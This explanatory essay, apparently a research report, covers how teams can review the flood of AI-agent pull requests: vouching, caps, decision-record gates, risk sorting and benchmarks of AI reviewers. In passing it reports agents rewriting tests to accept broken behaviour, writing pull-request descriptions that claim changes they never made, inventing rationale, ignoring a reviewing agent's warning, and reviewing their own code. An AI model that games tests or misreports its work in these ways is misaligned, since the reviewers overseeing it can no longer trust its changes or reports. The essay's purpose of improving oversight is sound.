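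Hashimoto, whose rules for Ghostty require contributors to understand their code, built a less drastic system in February 2026. In the system, described in his *Vouch* (2026), a trusted member of a project vouches for a newcomer, often with a short comment on GitHub. The software can automatically close pull requests from anyone without a vouch. Members can also denounce people, which blocks them. Projects can share their lists, so that people trusted in one project are welcome in another. Each project decides how people earn a vouch. In his announcement, quoted in Willison's *Vouch* (2026), Hashimoto says he is "not the value police for the world". He still labels the system experimental.

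Vouching replaces the effort that used to deter careless contributors, but it doesn't limit how much an accepted contributor sends. It also makes entry harder for careful newcomers, who need someone to trust them before maintainers will look at their work. If projects share lists, one mistaken denunciation can exclude a person from several projects.

Reviewers can instead set conditions for the change itself. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers consider AI-authored pull requests worth reviewing if they have a clear purpose, a bounded scope, concrete evidence that they work, an identifiable owner and a person who answers questions. A stranger can meet all of these conditions with one good change. But someone has to look at the pull request to check, which takes some of the attention that Vouch is meant to save.

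### Raising capacity instead

Some people would rather help reviewers read faster than hold back code. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled trial with over 200 engineers in which an AI review assistant cut review time per line by about 40%. If the shop's team achieved the same reduction, it would review about 330 lines an hour instead of 200, and its 7.5 hours would cover almost 17 changes a day instead of 10. The six engineers' agents would still produce 30 a day.

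The survey evidence is less encouraging. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, probably because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to such tools. Most users still believed that AI had made their reviews faster and better.

Authors can also save reviewers time. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had annotated the code before review, and reviewers found very few defects in it. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and concluded that the authors had found their own mistakes while explaining the code, and that their notes had not lulled the reviewers into missing defects. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey ranked an expected self-review before submission as the most helpful measure that didn't rely on AI reviewing, with 27% naming it among their top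 two. This supports Osmani's demand that authors check their work first, although a team that gains review capacity this way still needs to limit changes to less than its new capacity.

### People can work around a cap

Contributors can get around a limit on the number of changes by making each one larger, or around a limit on size by submitting more of them. Newman and colleagues warn that targets for lines of code or pull requests can create perverse incentives, and that AI makes such numbers trivial to game. An agent can split a change into any number of pieces in seconds, or compress it into fewer lines that are harder to read. On GitHub, a contributor who has reached the limit can still prepare any number of drafts. A cap in one project also doesn't stop someone from sending changes to hundreds of projects, a problem GitHub is exploring ways to address.

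Limiting both the number and the size of changes closes the simplest of these loopholes. Colleagues who have to review each other's code are also likely to notice when someone cheats, whereas strangers have less to lose by cheating. A harder problem is that a cap treats all changes alike. An urgent security fix takes up one slot, the same as a new colour for a button, which is one reason to sort changes by risk.

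### Competitors may not slow down

A manager may object that the company will fall behind if its competitors don't limit their agents. Under the queue model, the loss should be small as long as the competitors also read every change. Suppose both teams can review 10 changes a day. A competitor that submits 12 a day can ship only 10, and its backlog grows. A team that limits submissions to 9.5 a day ships 9.5, and each change takes two days on average to get through.

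A competitor that merges code without reading it can ship all 12, and it stays ahead unless later failures and repairs set it back by more than it gained.

Even managers who want careful review may not leave time for it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of developers said they felt pressure to review faster more often than they did before AI-assisted coding, while 13% said they felt it less often. One developer said that leaders "just assume that AI can do something in 40 minutes" and don't allow time for review. A limit on changes is unlikely to last past the first deadline unless the person who sets the deadline has agreed to the limit.

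### Small changes can hide a large one

Each of the 21 pieces in Thoughtworks' example may look reasonable to a reviewer who never sees the whole change. Someone reviewing the seventh piece can confirm that it matches its description and still not know whether the login service needed rewriting.

Pieces can also conflict with one another. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *BulkPR-Bench* that reviewers normally judge one change against the current code, while changes made in parallel can interfere. Suppose one engineer changes the shop's code to subtract vouchers from an order's total, while a colleague's agent changes the shipping check to subtract them there. Each change is correct on its own. Once the team merges both, the shop subtracts vouchers twice when it checks for free shipping. A customer who redeems a 10-euro voucher on a 65-euro order then counts as having spent 45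 euros and pays for shipping she should get free.

AI models are not yet dependable enough to take over managing pull requests. Xiong and colleagues tested them on queues of interacting pull requests from 18 codebases, and only 8 of 324 runs completed a queue exactly.

A team can reduce the problem by splitting a large change where its parts are independent. The Bloomberg agent does this when it applies a style rule to one directory at a time and lists the remaining directories as later tasks. Parts that depend on each other need a shared explanation. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks his team to keep a plan alongside the code, explaining the design and the reasons for it. A reviewer who has read the plan can judge whether each part fits the design and whether it conflicts with the others.

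## The view that a written record should be required before merging

Supporters of this view would block a merge until the repository contains a decision record explaining the change, because an explanation can't help reviewers if nobody writes it. The requirement gives reviewers more to read, but supporters expect it to save time overall because reviewers would no longer have to work out the reasons for a change from the code.

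### What code leaves out

Code shows what a program does but not which alternatives the team rejected. Pan's *The ADR Your Agent Never Read* describes a call to another team's system that looks outdated. The developers left it alone on purpose, because the other team can't handle retries. Updating the call would look like an easy improvement to anyone who doesn't know this.

A new engineer who suggests a change that won't work is told why and remembers. A coding agent typically starts each session without that memory, so it may propose the same rejected idea whenever it reads the code. Pan reports that teams with several agents have seen the same proposal in three pull requests in a week, though he doesn't name the teams.

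The reasons behind an agent's changes are also easy to lose. During a session the agent reads files, rejects some options and takes corrections from the developer, but *The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* points out that usually only the changed code reaches the pull request. One developer told Newman and colleagues that when AI has written a whole change, the reviewer also has to ask whether it is the right change.

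Supporters want to make the record a condition of merging because documents that nobody consults don't stop a bad change. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes a scenario in which an agent writes 340 lines of clean code that pass every test. The code writes directly to the customer database, a practice the team banned two years earlier because it skips the audit log. The ban and its reason are in the team's records, but the reviewer, who joined three months ago, approves the change. Two weeks later, someone notices that audit entries are missing.

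### How decision records developed

The idea is older than coding agents. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) traces it to issue-based information systems, a public planning method for setting out each issue, the positions people took and the arguments for and against them. In 2004 the software researcher Jan Bosch proposed documenting a system's overall structure, or architecture, as a set of decisions. An international standard adopted the concept in 2011, according to van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard.

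Michael Nygard gave the written record its usual form in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, published by Cognitect in November 2011. He argued that a newcomer who doesn't know the reason for a decision can only accept or reverse it blindly, and that a team that blindly accepts too many decisions becomes afraid to change anything. He proposed recording each decision in a numbered text file of one or two pages, stored with the code, that gives the context, the decision, its status and its consequences. If the team later reverses the decision, it keeps the file and marks it as superseded. Nygard's evidence was limited to six to ten developers who had worked with such records since August, all of whom said they appreciated the context.

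His post reached a team at IBM that was building what became the Watson Discovery Service. Runde and Keeling recall that one of the team's engineers had spent his first two months sifting through requirements and tracking people down to find out what the team could build.

*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a more recent description on the software author Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons, and suggests noting how confident the team is and what should make it reconsider. The usual format still has no place to record who had the authority to decide, as *Record Sufficiency* points out. That matters more when an agent may have made the choice, which is a good reason to add a named person to the record.

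Pan believes that few teams kept writing records because each one took, by his estimate, half an hour to write and mostly benefited strangers years later. He estimates that a person now needs three minutes to check an agent's draft, and says the next agent session can use it immediately. He assumes that the person really does check the draft.

### Four kinds of documentation gate

A decision-record gate blocks work that conflicts with a recorded decision or introduces an unrecorded one. Howard's *Stop your AI agent from ignoring your architecture* describes one for Claude Code, which can run small scripts called hooks at fixed points in a session. The hooks block edits to most project files until a second AI agent, the "architect", has compared the proposed change with the decision records. If the change fails, the files stay locked. If it passes, the first agent can edit them for ten minutes,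 and each edit restarts the timer.

Howard added the lock after an agent ignored a review. The agent was removing an unused part of a program when the architect warned that a test depended on it. The agent left both the part and the test unchanged and carried on with other work.

His gate still has gaps. If the architect returns no verdict, the files unlock, because Howard didn't want a crashed reviewer to block the project permanently. A script also marks a record as "accepted" once the decision has been in production for 14 days, so the label doesn't mean a person agreed with the decision. The hooks act on one agent's edits, not on the merge. *ADR in Code* (2026) covers the pull request stage with an AI reviewer that compares every pull request with the records and quotes any rule the changes break.

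At a specification gate, a person approves what the agent will build before it starts. In the shipping example, the person who sets prices would settle the voucher question at this stage. A person can then reject a bad design before anyone has to read 3,000 lines of code. The *Feature Matrix* for Bernstein, an open source program that coordinates coding agents, lists such a mode. But agents can depart from an approved plan, so the development toolkit gzkit has the agent run structural tests after each file and has a person confirm at the end that the result fits the architecture.

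The third kind of gate requires reference documentation, such as instructions and lists of commands, to match the code. Bernstein's *Docs drift playbook* ties most documents to particular source files and lists the changes that should prompt an update. By default, the automated check only confirms that the named source file still exists, so a page can pass even if it describes the file incorrectly.

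The check also doesn't stop a merge, since it only posts a comment on the pull request. According to Bernstein's *Merge-gate stack*, the project can't require the check for every pull request because it doesn't run on those that touch no relevant files, so the blocking check runs after the merge. The rules for context files are stricter. Bernstein regenerates these files before a merge and adds the corrections to the pull request, and a separate command fails if any copy differs from the master version. Bernstein is still in beta and has one maintainer, so it shows how such checks work but not how well they serve a large team.

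The last kind of gate tests the submitter instead of the repository. Ghostty does this informally by requiring contributors to explain a change without AI tools. IslandBytes describes an automated version in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*. An AI model writes three multiple-choice questions about the changed lines. Only the pull request's author may answer, and the merge stays blocked until all three answers are right.

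Others apply the idea to reviewers. dkamm's *PR Quiz* is a tool that quizzes the person who has just approved a change, by default only if it alters at least 100 lines. Litt (2026), in *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, has a personal rule of not sending code to colleagues until he has passed a five-question quiz on it, and he does the same when he reviews theirs.

### OpenAI's repository experiment

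OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) is the most detailed account of repository documents written for agents. It describes a team that began building a product for internal use in late August 2025 without writing any code by hand. After five months, the team's Codex agents had produced about a million lines of code, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven by the end.

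The team began with one large AGENTS.md file. It took up space that the agents needed for the task and the code, gave so many rules that none stood out, and quickly went out of date. The team cut the file to about 100 lines and used it as a table of contents for a folder of documents. The folder includes design documents marked as verified or unverified, product specifications, a generated description of the database and a file that grades the quality of each part of the system. For complex work, the agents also keep a plan with a log of progress and decisions, and the team stores completed plans beside active ones.

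The folder must hold everything the agents need, because they can't see what people agreed in a chat or a meeting. Automated checks test whether the documents are up to date, linked to one another and correctly structured. An agent also searches regularly for documents that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to fix them. When a written rule isn't enough, the team turns it into an automated check and includes repair instructions for the agent in the error message.

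The experiment supports keeping records in the repository, but not requiring people to write them before a merge. Codex wrote all the documents, including the design history. The team has few blocking merge gates and doesn't require human review, because it considers mistakes easy to correct and delays harmful. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible where agents produce less code, and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, adds that OpenAI has an interest in showing that AI can maintain code, and that the account includes too little about checking whether the product does what it should.

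Keeping records current matters more with agents than with people. An engineer who sees that a document contradicts the code will usually trust the code, whereas Pan warns that an agent may "correct" new code to fit a decision the team has abandoned. *Coding agents love decision records* describes an agent that kept an outdated storage design because a record still listed it as mandatory, then added another layer of code to make a new feature fit. The developer now tells agents to treat accepted records as binding, but to stop and report the conflict if a task contradicts one.

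### A record for a payment retry

A written record can preserve reasons that nobody could learn from the code. On 14 April 2026, an agent changed the payment code at ChurchWiseAI, which makes software for churches. The change passed the automated checks, but the program then reported success even when it had failed to set up a customer's account, and one paying church never got its service. The company decided to block changes to such code unless they came with proof of a working test on the live site. ChurchWiseAI's *Add critical-path CI gate to block unverified merges* also explains that the company rejected human review as the safeguard because the founder doesn't review pull requests before merging them.

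Suppose an agent at the online shop notices that some card payments fail because the payment processor doesn't reply in time, and it adds automatic retries. The danger is that a missing reply doesn't mean a failed payment. The processor may have charged the card and the reply may have got lost, in which case a second request can charge the customer again. A short decision record could read:

> Record 14: Retrying card payments
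>
> Status: Accepted
>
> Context: About 1% of payment requests get no reply during the evening peak. When that happens, we can't tell whether the processor charged the card.
>
> Decision: We will resend a request after ten seconds without a reply, at most twice. Every attempt for an order carries the same payment key, so the processor can recognise a repeat and return the first result instead of charging again.
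>
> Risk: If the key changes between attempts, a customer may pay twice.
>
> Alternatives rejected: No retries, because customers who see an error often order again and may pay twice anyway. Checking the payment's status first, because status reports can be a minute late.
>
> Revisit if: We change processor, the processor starts keeping keys for less than 24 hours, or a customer reports a double charge.
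>
> Owner: Elena Novak, who made this decision and answers questions about it.

If the agent's code creates a new key for each attempt, the tests may still pass, because a simulated processor that always replies never triggers a retry. A reviewer who has read the record will know to check the key first. Pan also recommends a one-line comment in the code that points to the record, so that the next agent to edit the payment call finds it.

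The shop can automate part of the gate:

| Item | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A change to the payment code comes with a new or updated record, and no section is empty | Whether the stated reason was the real one |
| Links | Every link leads to an existing file or record | Whether the linked page supports the claim |
| Owner | The name belongs to a current employee and not to an agent's account | Whether Novak read the record, understood it and agreed |
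| Changed interfaces | If the payment function takes new inputs, its reference page changes too | Whether the new description is correct and complete |
| Alternatives | The record lists at least two options | Whether anyone considered them, or whether a better one is missing |

An AI reviewer can also compare the record with the code. It could detect that the code creates a new key each time, but it couldn't determine from the repository whether the processor stores keys for 24 hours. Somebody has to ask the processor or test it.

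### An agent can write whatever passes the gate

The agent that added the retries could write Record 14 in seconds, listing alternatives that nobody considered and naming an owner who never opened the file. The requirement would then give reviewers more to read without making anyone think harder about the change.

A record written by an agent may not match the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and found that 406 of them, or 1.7%, had descriptions highly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions classified by hand, the most common fault, found in 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent hadn't made.

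The true rate is uncertain. The researchers scored each description by comparing its length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task with the actual change. In a sample of 600 they checked by hand, the score caught only 55% of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms. Some cases may be unfinished work, since the researchers advise reviewers to look for empty changes and "work in progress" labels. Above all, the score can't detect a false reason. A description of Record 14's retries could match the code and still give a made-up reason for them.

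An agent can invent details even when it has a transcript of the discussion. *GADR* (2026) used AI to draft decision records from the transcripts of five software design meetings. In one record, for a computer game, the system added a requirement for 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users, though nobody had mentioned either figure. Students who evaluated records from their own projects still agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 cases. A record can state the right decision but include a false reason, which a later team might treat as a firm requirement.

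*The Missing Layer in Agent Code Review* acknowledges that an agent asked to summarise its reasoning at the end of a session may make some of it up or tidy it. The paper proposes recording decisions as the agent makes them, but most coding agents can't yet do this. Such a record would also preserve only the agent's side of the decision and wouldn't show that a person had thought about it.

### Reasons in a person's own words

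One remedy is to make people write the rationale themselves. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion among 22 practitioners and academics in July 2026. Participants counted drafting decision records among the most common and least controversial uses of AI, but agreed that people must make the decisions and answer for them. One participant's organisation lets only people edit the document that sets its basic technical rules.

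Writing an explanation can expose gaps in understanding that a person would miss when reading a fluent draft. *Architecture Decision Record* argues that writing clarifies a group's thinking and brings disagreements into the open. If Novak has to explain in her own words why a retry is safe, she may notice that she doesn't know how long the processor keeps a key.

But this gives up much of the time Pan hopes to save. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent fill in the context and links while a person writes the decision, the reason and the conditions for revisiting it. In Record 14, the person's part is only a few sentences. No software can prove that Novak wrote them, so the rule still depends partly on trust.

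Reviewers may not give much weight to explanations. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that, before approving an AI-authored pull request, they considered their own reasoning more important than tests or explanations. They also valued a clear statement of who owns the change. These are reported preferences, not observed behaviour, but they suggest that a record should give reviewers facts they can check and a person to ask, rather than a long argument for approval.

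### Records only for consequential decisions

By Pan's figure, writing one record a day by hand would take half an hour. Writing one for each of the ten changes the shop's team can review in a day would take five hours, two-thirds of its review time. Requiring a record for every change also encourages people to stop reading. Van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls call this "fly-by approval" and compare it to the way people dismiss cookie banners.

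Nygard limited records to decisions that affect a system's structure, interfaces, dependencies, construction techniques or general qualities such as speed and security. Howard's architect agent applies a similar test, ignoring a routine update to a library the project already uses but asking for a record when an agent adds a new way of accessing the database. GitHub recommends a narrower rule under which reviewers require a justification when an agent adds a helper function, because agents often duplicate existing ones.

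Agents also make many choices too small to justify a record written by a person. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) proposes automatically logging these choices and their alternatives while the agent writes the code. The shop could keep such a log to search later and require human-written reasons only for decisions like the payment retry.

The difficulty is recognising a consequential decision in time. Howard considers a missed decision more dangerous than a false alarm, and concedes that his architect agent can only approximately identify which decisions are consequential. The shop could require a record for any change to its payment files, but that rule wouldn't cover a change to the order in which the shipping code subtracts vouchers, which also affects what customers pay.

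### Spot questioning

A colleague can also question the owner about a record without warning. *quizzing-before-approving*, an instruction file for AI-run quizzes, suggests asking what the change does, which alternatives exist, what must always remain true, how it could fail and how far its effects reach. For Record 14, a colleague could ask what happens if the processor charges the card but its reply gets lost, and someone who understands the decision can answer in a sentence.

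Automated quizzes are easier to cheat on. IslandBytes allows unlimited attempts and hides the answers in the pull request's comments, in a simple encoding that an agent could decode. An AI model also writes both the questions and the answers, so a developer who understands the code may fail if the model misunderstands it.

A team needs to question people about only a random sample of records. If the technical lead picks one record in five, someone who signs ten without reading them has about an 11% chance of never being asked (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). The lead gets the best evidence by asking in person, when the signer can't consult an agent.

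## The view that people should review only the riskier changes

Supporters of risk sorting want people to read the changes that could do serious harm, and tests and automated review to handle most of the rest. The safest changes could merge without anyone looking at them. A throughput limit, by contrast, applies equally to every change, however much harm it could do.

### The case for unequal scrutiny

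Julien Danjou runs Mergify, a company that sells merge automation. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* (2026), he reports that each Mergify engineer produced 1.3 pull requests per working day in 2023 and is on pace for 2.7 in 2026, while a reviewer can still handle only as many as before. He argues that giving every change the same review made sense when there were few changes, but now leads reviewers to skim everything, including the changes that most need attention.

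Danjou would save careful review for changes that alter behaviour, touch interfaces shared by several parts of a system, or are hard to reverse. Mistakes in other changes do less harm because the team can restore the old version. Tools can also take over some review work permanently. For example, Go programmers stopped arguing about code layout in reviews once a tool called gofmt began to format everyone's code the same way. Danjou uses AI reviewers too, but he trusts them only to judge whether code works as described. They won't detect that a flawless change is wasted work because the company will drop the feature next quarter.

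Osmani argued in June 2026 that the idea of a person reading every line "is over". In his view, the right amount of human review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. He thinks someone working alone on a product without users can let AI review almost everything, but a team that maintains an old system for many customers should have a person review the parts that could hurt someone. He has Claude Code or Codex sort incoming pull requests by risk, spends a few minutes confirming the ones they mark as safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. He never merges automatically based on an agent's review.

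Anthropic's August 2026 guide to the software development lifecycle, *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, recommends layers of automated review "with human review reserved for regulated and critical code". Its detailed instructions, however, still require a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the codebase, to approve each pull request, and the agent that wrote the code cannot approve it. The owner can concentrate on the purpose and risk of a change while AI reviewers look for faults.

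Mergify is developing tools that route changes by risk, and Anthropic sells coding agents and an automated review service. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to play down how much goes wrong when people stop reading changes, though this doesn't refute their argument.

### Sorting three changes

The shop's team could turn this advice into four questions, starting with what a change touches. Harjot Gill, chief executive of the review vendor CodeRabbit, would always send changes to payments, access rights, database structure and shared interfaces to an engineer who owns that area. The shop should also include its tests and merge gates. Osmani warns that agents sometimes break a feature and then rewrite its test to accept the broken behaviour, so a person should read changed tests even more carefully than changed code.

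The team then asks how hard the change would be to undo. Restoring old code may take minutes, but the team can't undo a leak of customers' addresses. It also considers how many systems depend on the changed code, and software can help count them.

Finally, the team asks how well tests cover the change. A coverage report shows only that a test ran a line, not that the test would fail if that line were wrong. Mutation testing, which Osmani recommends, checks this by planting mistakes in the code. For example, a tool might replace "at least 50 euros" with "more than 50 euros" in the shipping code, then run the tests to check whether any fail.

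A cautious rule lets the most worrying answer decide, so that good tests can't make up for harm nobody can undo. Here is how it could sort three changes:

| | Dependency update | Internal refactoring | Login permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | A bug-fix release of the outside library that formats dates on invoices | Splitting the long shipping function into three, with no intended change in behaviour | Letting support staff see customers' orders |
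| What it touches | One version number | Code that sets shipping charges | Access to personal data |
| Undoing it | Restore the old version | Restore the old code and refund any overcharges | Impossible once someone has seen the data |
| What depends on it | Invoices | Basket and checkout | Every page that shows an order |
| Tests | Check the dates on sample invoices | Cover the 50-euro limit and vouchers, but not orders sent abroad | Cover staff who should have access, but nobody who shouldn't |
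| Review | Merge automatically | Automated review and a short human check | Full review by the owner of the login code, plus a security check |

Danjou would merge the dependency update automatically if it passes the tests and a scan for unsafe libraries, and its release notes contain nothing unusual. The one-line change can still bring in thousands of lines that nobody at the shop has read, and a scan may miss a fault that nobody has reported yet. A person should therefore review an update to the library that handles card payments, even if it also changes only one line.

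For a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, Danjou suggests a spot check if the tests pass. The shop's reviewer knows from mutation testing that no test covers orders sent abroad, so she reads those lines and asks for a test.

The permissions change shows why passing the tests isn't enough. Suppose the agent's code displays an order to any logged-in user who enters its number. The tests all pass because they use only support staff accounts, but a customer could read a stranger's order by changing one digit in the address bar. The owner of the login code would ask who must be refused access, and the team would also need to test that those users are refused.

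### What the shop would save

The six engineers submit 30 changes of 150 lines a day but have time to read only 10 in full. Suppose the rule sends 12 changes to automatic merging, 12 to a ten-minute check and six to full review. The short checks take two hours and the full reviews four and a half, so one of the team's 7.5 hours of daily review time is left for busy days.

These proportions are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If nine changes need full review and only nine can merge automatically, the team needs 8.75 hours and falls behind. The quickest way to shorten the queue is then to call more changes low-risk, so the team should agree on what counts as low-risk before it is under pressure.

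### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The savings are worthwhile only if automated review catches enough of the problems in changes that people no longer read. Yang, He and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report the largest recent test in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). They collected 1,000 past changes from 98 open source projects, each containing a bug that a person had later identified. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported only afterwards. AI reviewers examined each original change without being told that it contained a bug, and ranked their findings by severity. A panel of three AI models then judged whether any of the first five findings described the known bug.

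The best system, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. It took about ten minutes and cost about three dollars per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had found 47.7%. If the Opus 5 system had replaced the human reviewers, it would have found 79.6% of the bugs they caught and 64.2% of the bugs they missed.

Yang and colleagues also report that people alone caught 50% of the bugs and that people and the best AI reviewer together would have caught 82.1%. They chose half the bugs because reviewers had caught them, so the 50% doesn't measure how well people review. The test also leaves out any bug that nobody has discovered.

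Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from two large internal codebases at one company. The AI models could not have seen this code in training. The bugs were also harder to spot, as only 22.8% were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs.

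Two other tests give lower figures. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of nine systems detected about a third of known defects in 174 changes to Python projects. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that automated reviewers identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

Much of the difference probably comes from the systems tested. Pereira and colleagues used older or smaller models than Opus 5, such as GPT-5.2, and gave some of them only the changed lines and a single attempt. The defects in their test also came from bug reports on already merged code, so the fairer comparison is with the 64.2% that Opus 5 achieved on bugs that had been merged undetected. In the test based on human comments, a system gets no credit for finding a valid problem that the original reviewers missed.

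A team should therefore find out how well its own AI reviewer performs before using it in place of human reviewers. Suppose the shop automatically merges 240 changes over 20 working days, and one in twenty contains a bug that the tests miss. An AI reviewer that catches 71.9% of those 12 bugs would miss three or four, while one that catches a third would miss eight.

### Useful comments can hide missed bugs

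Vendors often publish figures on how developers respond to an AI reviewer's comments. These figures show whether the comments are worth reading, but not how many bugs the reviewer missed. Osmani cites Anthropic's report that its engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), from the review vendor Kodus, reports that developers turned 33% of 180,739 AI suggestions into code, and that the monthly share rose from 25% to 48% over eight months.

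Pereira and colleagues rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were could easily trust it too much. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide which changes to merge.

### Changes that AI reviewers handle badly

Yang and colleagues also examined which changes AI reviewers are most likely to miss bugs in, after accounting for differences in size, language and other factors. The odds of finding a bug were 48% lower in a change meant to fix another bug than in one that added a feature, perhaps because the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works. The odds were also lower in large changes and in those that mixed code, tests and configuration. They were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as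 when finding it required wider knowledge.

These results suggest that the shop could also require human review for changes that are unusually large, mix several kinds of files or depend on facts that aren't in the codebase. The voucher question in the shipping example depended on such a fact, since only the person who sets the prices knew the answer. Bug fixes also deserve more caution than their small size suggests.

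In one comparison, people did better than AI reviewers on problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse on severe bugs. This complicates the usual division of labour, in which people look for serious faults and machines deal with minor ones. The comparison again relies on which bugs reviewers happened to catch, so it is less direct than a test in which people and machines review the same changes. But it supports using both on risky changes, as Osmani recommends for payment code. It also means that maintenance problems in routine changes are more likely to be missed when people stop reading them. In Bacchelli and Bird's study, improvements to working code made up 29% of review comments, twice the share about defects.

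### Changes that only AI reviewers comment on

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026), a study of 3,109 pull requests by coding agents to real projects on GitHub, appears to count against automated review. It compared pull requests that only people had commented on with those that only automated reviewers had commented on, leaving out any with a formal approval or a request for changes.

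| Comments from | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% | 10.03% |
| Automated reviewers only | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% | 19.93% |

The researchers then measured noise in the 98 closed, unmerged pull requests that had received only automated comments. They counted a comment as signal if it contained keywords for serious problems, such as crashes or security holes, or for important ones, such as poor performance, and they checked the matches by hand. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, less than 30% of the comments were signal. Twelve of the 13 automated reviewers averaged below 60% signal.

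Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but their design can't establish this. They didn't measure noise in merged pull requests, where it may have been just as high. A project may also have left a change to the bots because nobody wanted it, in which case it would have failed whatever the bots wrote. A high merge rate doesn't prove that the reviews were good either, since a reviewer who finds serious faults should sometimes prevent a merge. The figures are consistent with poor automated comments, but they may mainly show that changes are more likely to be merged when someone in the project takes an interest.

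### AI reviewing AI

When one agent writes a change and another reviews it, both may misunderstand the same thing. Osmani expects models to have "broadly correlated blind spots", particularly if they come from the same family, and to agree confidently when both are wrong. If he is right, a sorting rule that allows changes to merge with only an AI reviewer's approval would be least reliable for the changes that the authoring agent was most likely to get wrong.

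Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, measured how often AI reviews AI-written code in public. They searched GitHub's activity records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for text and account names that identify particular AI products. Of the 2.83 million agent-written pull requests they found, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. In 208,145 cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code, as when GitHub's Copilot reviews its own code. In 45,269 cases, or about 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests, a different product reviewed the code, most often Copilot reviewing code by OpenAI's Codex. Some pull requests received both kinds of review.

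Cross-product reviews rose from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third. These counts are minimums because agents don't always leave an identifiable trace. The records also don't indicate whether a person reviewed the same change, so the study can't show how often AI was the only reviewer.

The comment counts don't suggest that AI products review their own code more leniently. Four products appeared often enough as both author and reviewer to compare, and three of them wrote 58% to 65% more comments per pull request, on average, when reviewing their own code. But most of this gap comes from a minority of heavily discussed changes, and the two groups of pull requests may differ in size and language. Comment counts also don't measure whether a reviewer missed a bug.

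Product names may not show which AI reviewers share blind spots either, because two products can use the same underlying model and one product can use several. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose a direct test in which researchers plant known bugs in realistic changes and compare reviewers that use the model that wrote the change, a related model and an independent one. The bug-finding tests described above don't settle the question, because many of their bugs come from code that people wrote before coding agents were common.

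Osmani recommends two reviewers of different kinds for risky code. He cites an engineer who ran four AI review tools on 146 pull requests. The tools flagged 617 places, of which 93.4% were flagged by only one tool and none by all four. This is a good reason to expect a second tool to flag more places, but it doesn't show how many of the flagged places were real bugs. It also can't rule out shared blind spots, because the 617 places exclude any bug that all four tools missed.

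Adding AI reviewers can be expensive. In tests by Yang and colleagues, using several agents improved bug detection by 4.7% at more than five times the cost. Instructing a single agent to explore more thoroughly improved detection by up to 5.8% and raised the cost by 10%.

### Recognising a risky change

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...*, VentureBeat). The survey, released in November 2026 and sponsored by CodeRabbit, covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 answered every question.

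People at those organisations still review code. In the same survey, 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. That verification removes false alarms but doesn't catch bugs the AI reviewer misses. Many of the human reviews are also shallow. When reviewing AI-generated code, 58% understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

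The survey raises more doubt about whether reviewers can identify the riskier changes. Sixty-eight percent of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far a change's effects could spread. Only 14% said their organisations have clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and apply them consistently. The survey's sponsor sells review tools and benefits from such answers, and people who find review difficult may have been more willing to respond. Even so, if reviewers say they often can't tell which changes need closer scrutiny, a team can't safely rely on each reviewer's instinct to pick them out.

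A written rule helps with the obvious cases, because software can check whether a change touches the payment files, but it will miss some risky changes in ordinary-looking files. An AI model can sort changes by what they do, as Osmani's agents do, but Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions or comments in the code. If the agent that wrote the permissions change had described it as a small display fix, the sorting agent might have classed it as low-risk.

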